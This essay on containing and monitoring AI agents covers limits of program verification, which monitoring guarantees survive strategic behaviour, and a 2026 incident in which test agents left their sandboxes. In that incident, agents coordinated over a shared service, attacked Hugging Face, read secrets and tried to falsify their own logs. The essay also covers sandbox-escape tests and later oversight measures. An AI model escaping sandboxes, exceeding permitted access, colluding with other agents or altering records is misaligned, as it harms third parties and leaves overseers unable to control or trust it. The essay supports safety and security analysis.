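In a 1975 comment summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. He considered giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but it was unclear whether this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the computer. His conclusion about legitimate channels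 suits output such as a bill, which can follow a standard form, but it doesn't apply to the tank, where the output sent through the legitimate channel is the product itself.

### Why no procedure can judge every program

The operator could relax many of these limits if a tool could read the module's code and determine whether it would ever misbehave, but no tool can do this for every program. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written and some programs have it while others don't.

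The tank shows why. Suppose the tank is full, so that 100 is a harmful setting, and consider this module, where P can be any program:

```
run P until it stops
return 100
```

The module returns 100 only if P stops. So a tool that could decide for every module whether it ever returns a harmful setting could decide for every program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

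In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same argument to an AI system far more capable than people. They define containment as a strategy that stops the system when it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to decide whether the system's program is harmful. They assume that the system can run any program on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, so by the argument above, no procedure can always decide correctly. They add that approximate methods would leave at least a small rate of error.

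*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusion. It points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers need to judge particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Developers can also write programs in a form that is easier to check, and could in principle design an AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

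A checker can reject any code it can't prove safe. LFI's verifier does this with an instruction allowlist, because it's impossible in general to decide whether arbitrary machine code stays inside its memory region. Sotoudeh and Yedidia call this approach "sound but incomplete", meaning that the checker never accepts an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones.

This reply meets the definition that Alfonseca and colleagues use. Their containment strategy has to stop every harmful run and permit every harmless one, and the theorem shows that no strategy can do both for all programs. A supervisor can still stop every harmful run by never running anything. The unavoidable errors can therefore all be refusals of harmless programs, and the practical question is how much useful work remains. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise this trade-off between security and usefulness, and doubt that restricted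 programs could solve the problems people would want a superintelligent system to solve.

The supervisor can also avoid predicting what the module will do. It can wait 100 milliseconds and use the fallback controller if no answer has come, without knowing whether P ever stops. If the answer is 100, the supervisor can compare it with the water level and reject it. Both checks are simple and work for any program.

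They work because overflow has an exact definition, unlike "harm to humans". CSER likewise warns that its reply shows only that AI systems are predictable in principle, and that complicated programs may still have consequences their designers didn't intend.

### Which guarantees survive

A guarantee survives strategic behaviour if it limits what the module can reach or cause, whatever the module infers. It fails if it rests on evidence that the module can shape:

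| Method | Does the guarantee survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory boundaries, separate processes, virtual machines | yes | they block the same accesses in tests and in real use |
| Permissions and credentials outside the sandbox | yes, for resources out of reach | the module can still misuse what it may use |
| Security automata | yes, for the rule they encode | they check each step before it takes effect |
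| Simplex threshold | yes, for the hazard in its model | it depends on the tank, valve and sensor |
| Limits on the output rate | yes, as a limit on quantity | even one bit may be too much |
| Heartbeats and checkpoints | no | the module produces them itself |
| Anomaly detectors and AI classifiers | no | their error rates come from past behaviour |
| Test records | no | the module may recognise the tests |
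| Voting among copies | no | the copies can fail together |
| Restarts | no | each one may be a new attempt |

The methods in the lower half are still worth having. A watchdog stops a module that goes silent, whatever the reason. Tests remove ordinary bugs, which are probably more common than strategic behaviour, and even an unreliable monitor can cut short a long series of attempts. None of these methods is a guarantee by itself. The field of AI control studies how to use AI models safely even if they are working against their developers, so its methods are designed for strategic behaviour from the start.

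The methods in the upper half protect the host only if engineers have built them correctly, and mistakes in building them are more serious when the module acts strategically. Suppose only one input in a trillion triggers a flaw in the sandbox. A buggy module that sends ten random inputs a second would take about 3,000 years on average to hit it, so an operator worried only about accidents can reasonably ignore the flaw. A module that searches for flaws may find it in its first hour. Exhaustive checks such as the one on LFI's instructions, and interfaces as narrow as one number, therefore give much more assurance against a strategic module than years of trouble-free operation.

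## The record of AI agents that acted outside their sandboxes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

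The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must exploit it and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access. Agents could install software only from an internal package service, which the sandboxes shared. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its products use to block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability.

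Some of the tasks were probably impossible. About 22% of them (198) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

### What staff saw and when they acted

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | nothing that stopped the activity |
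| 27 June | a security alert, which they traced to ExploitGym agents and an improvised message board | on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | the package service had failed, and someone had gained administrator-level control of it | took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
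| 19 July | another security alert | began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | evidence that their own agents were involved | informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool had worked, and responders had identified the test and the message board. The failure was in the decision that followed. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance, so the June responders' findings apparently never reached them.

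On 5 July, staff treated the failed service much like a crash. They repaired it, closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests. The restart gave the agents another attempt, and they had internet access again in the first minutes of 8 July.

During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents also read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, in OpenAI's own cloud systems. Some were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In five and a half hours, the tank module would make about 200,000 proposals. The supervisor therefore has to remove the module's control of the valve before people investigate.

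Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### How the agents worked together

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, 94% never used the board.

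The participating agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Others risked their own chance of passing the test by running experiments to get information for the group. METR also found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

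Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. These statements can both be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. A supervisor should log actions where the agent cannot alter the log, and have monitors read that log.

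METR's evidence has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts, about 1,300 of them, were too many and too long to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

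OpenAI also set the scope. Fortune (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July, while METR says it officially began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own response, so the account of what staff knew and did comes almost entirely from OpenAI, while the account of the agents' behaviour has some independent support.

### Other incidents and controlled tests

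Anthropic disclosed that its models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests and attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) mentions a milder case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

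Incident reports cover only what somebody noticed, and they rarely include how many agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it. Controlled tests can fill part of this gap. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a benchmark with 18 scenarios in which a model tries to leave a container. The successful escapes used known weaknesses, which careful operators can remove, but newer models may be better at escaping.

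Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work, to escape an ordinary virtual machine. The company counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host without completing. The last one succeeded after the tester rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the newest source code, and it relied partly on previously unreported flaws. The model worked for about 12 hours with very little help.

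The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, Amazon's microVM, but it crashed the host through kernel flaws that newer versions had already fixed. If the host controlled a water tank, the crash would still be a serious failure because the host couldn't move the valve. The tester called Firecracker a substantially harder target but thought the model might have succeeded with more time. These results come from one model on one person's machine, so they show that such escapes are possible but not how often they happen.

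### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that many sandboxes are badly built, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face. Much of OpenAI's account supports him. Many sandboxes used the same credentials for a shared service, and OpenAI required microVMs for all these workloads only after the incident. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the service in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

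But the agents also used previously unknown flaws, which no configuration checklist can include. And after any sandbox fails, people can easily call it "badly configured". The TechRadar article describes a public scheme that scores a sandbox on seven layers, such as its network boundary and its handling of credentials. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4, where 1 means that the program inside can ignore the restriction and 3 means that the kernel enforces it irreversibly. If operators published these scores before a test, a failure of a high-scoring sandbox could be evidence against the configuration view.

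Trail of Bits blames the amount of code that an ordinary virtual machine exposes. Even a display adds code that an agent can attack. The security writer Schneier (2026) agrees in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* but adds no evidence of his own. The remedy would be a smaller boundary like Firecracker's, along with fast updates, fewer permissions and less time for each agent.

A smaller virtual machine alone would not have stopped the July intrusion, because the agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that agents in separate sandboxes also used such a service, a shared package store, to leave instructions for one another, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a computer worm and warns that email or shared documents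 could carry instructions between personal agents in the same way.

Suppose a water company runs the module at 1,000 tanks, each in its own microVM, and each module has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If a shared library server lets them exchange messages, one discovery is enough for all of them:

```
isolated     1,000 × 0.001             = 1 module out on average
connected    1,000 × (1 − 0.999^1,000) ≈ 632 modules out on average
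```

The boundary around each module is equally strong in both cases. The second figure assumes that every module uses what the others find. Most of OpenAI's agents didn't, but 700 did. The water company could greatly reduce this danger by giving each tank its own copy of the server.

Anthropic reports that the mature isolation layers in its products held, while a newer proxy it had built itself failed. This also suggests that the weakness lies outside the virtual machine itself. It fits the July incident fairly well, since the weak point there was also a supporting service that let agents reach beyond their boundary.

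These views are mostly about different parts of the same system, and better experiments could show how much each part contributes:

- To test the configuration view, researchers could give the same model the same tasks in sandboxes with high and low scores. If it gets out of the high-scoring ones nearly as often, configuration isn't the main problem.
- To test the claim about virtual machines, they could give one model equal time against an ordinary virtual machine, Firecracker and gVisor, all fully updated, and repeat each trial many times.
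- To test Green's concern, they could keep the sandboxes the same and vary only whether the agents share a service that they can write to.

After hardening its research network, OpenAI kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, then set teams of agents to attack the network. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of the connected services, and some escaped from virtual machines. This is some evidence against the idea that competent configuration is enough. However, the agents had an advantage because OpenAI gave them source code and configuration details, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

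Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Coder provides environments for developers and their agents. Edera, which sells an isolation product that competes with Firecracker, says in *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* that the Trail of Bits result confirms what it has argued from the start. Trail of Bits earns money from security reviews and had early access to OpenAI's model. Anthropic and OpenAI both want customers to trust their agents. These interests are a good reason to give more weight to tests that outsiders can repeat, though they don't make the findings wrong.

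### Changing the agents' behaviour

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the agents should not have attacked anyone even when they could. During training, some agents had received rewards after using tools or access they weren't meant to have, and this behaviour became more common as training went on.

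In preliminary tests, the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Even so, the same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and any one that succeeded could have helped the others through a message board. Because the result comes from tests, it is also weaker evidence about a model that can recognise them.

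### Paused training and wider monitoring

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Automated systems check all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have access to tools. The systems should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

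The second time limit addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than the first, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its detection methods by studying this incident, so they should be good at recognising it. An earlier alert also might not have helped, given how staff handled the one in June.

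On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements were in place, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Diario TI, the monitors detected this in less than 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The automatic stop failed, however, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The response was much faster than in May, when OpenAI began to shut the tests down 54 days after agents got onto the internet, but stopping the run again took longer than detecting the problem.

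OpenAI then paused its frontier training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October without live internet access. Agents now practise on a stored copy of parts of the web. After the attacks by its own agents, the company said that none of the ways out they had found was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents could still have found difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would catch, which are safe only if someone stops the agent in time.

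Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had also found several weaknesses in the monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

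OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Without a stated criterion, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI is acting on better evidence or commercial pressure if it later restores access.

### Safety cases for training

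In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases to make such decisions more systematically. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and its use for the most advanced AI models is still debated.

A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. For the tank, the claim might be that the module can't cause an overflow as long as the fallback controller takes over at 9.848 metres:

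| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor can move the valve | inspection of the wiring and attempts to move the valve from the module's computer | a forgotten maintenance connection |
| The fallback controller closes the valve within 5 seconds | regular timing tests | a worn valve |
| The level reading is at most 0.05 metres too low | comparison of two independent sensors | a fault that affects both |

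The last column makes the case useful after approval. If an engineer finds that the valve now takes 12 seconds to close, the second claim fails, and the module has to stop until someone changes the threshold or repairs the valve. OpenAI's staff had no such rule on 27 June. If the case for running ExploitGym had depended on agents being unable to communicate, discovering the message board would have ended the test.

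OpenAI has moved from proposing safety cases to using them. In an October statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that large-scale attacks by its own agents now form part of the safety cases used to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. It also says that monitoring now covers most uses of its frontier models, including every internal use with tools, and that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

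As with Anderson's hired attackers, a way out may exist even if the agents testing the boundary don't find one. Those agents run on today's strongest models, but a training run is meant to produce a stronger one, so a boundary that held at the start may not hold against the finished model. OpenAI has set aside computing power for continuous attacks, which helps if the attacking agents improve as quickly as the model in training.

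The choice of reviewer also matters. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The advisory group consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders, and the company has a strong commercial reason to continue training. METR's work shows that outsiders can examine an incident in a few days if a company gives them access. Reviewing a safety case before a training run would be more valuable, because the reviewers could object when the company would lose little by stopping.
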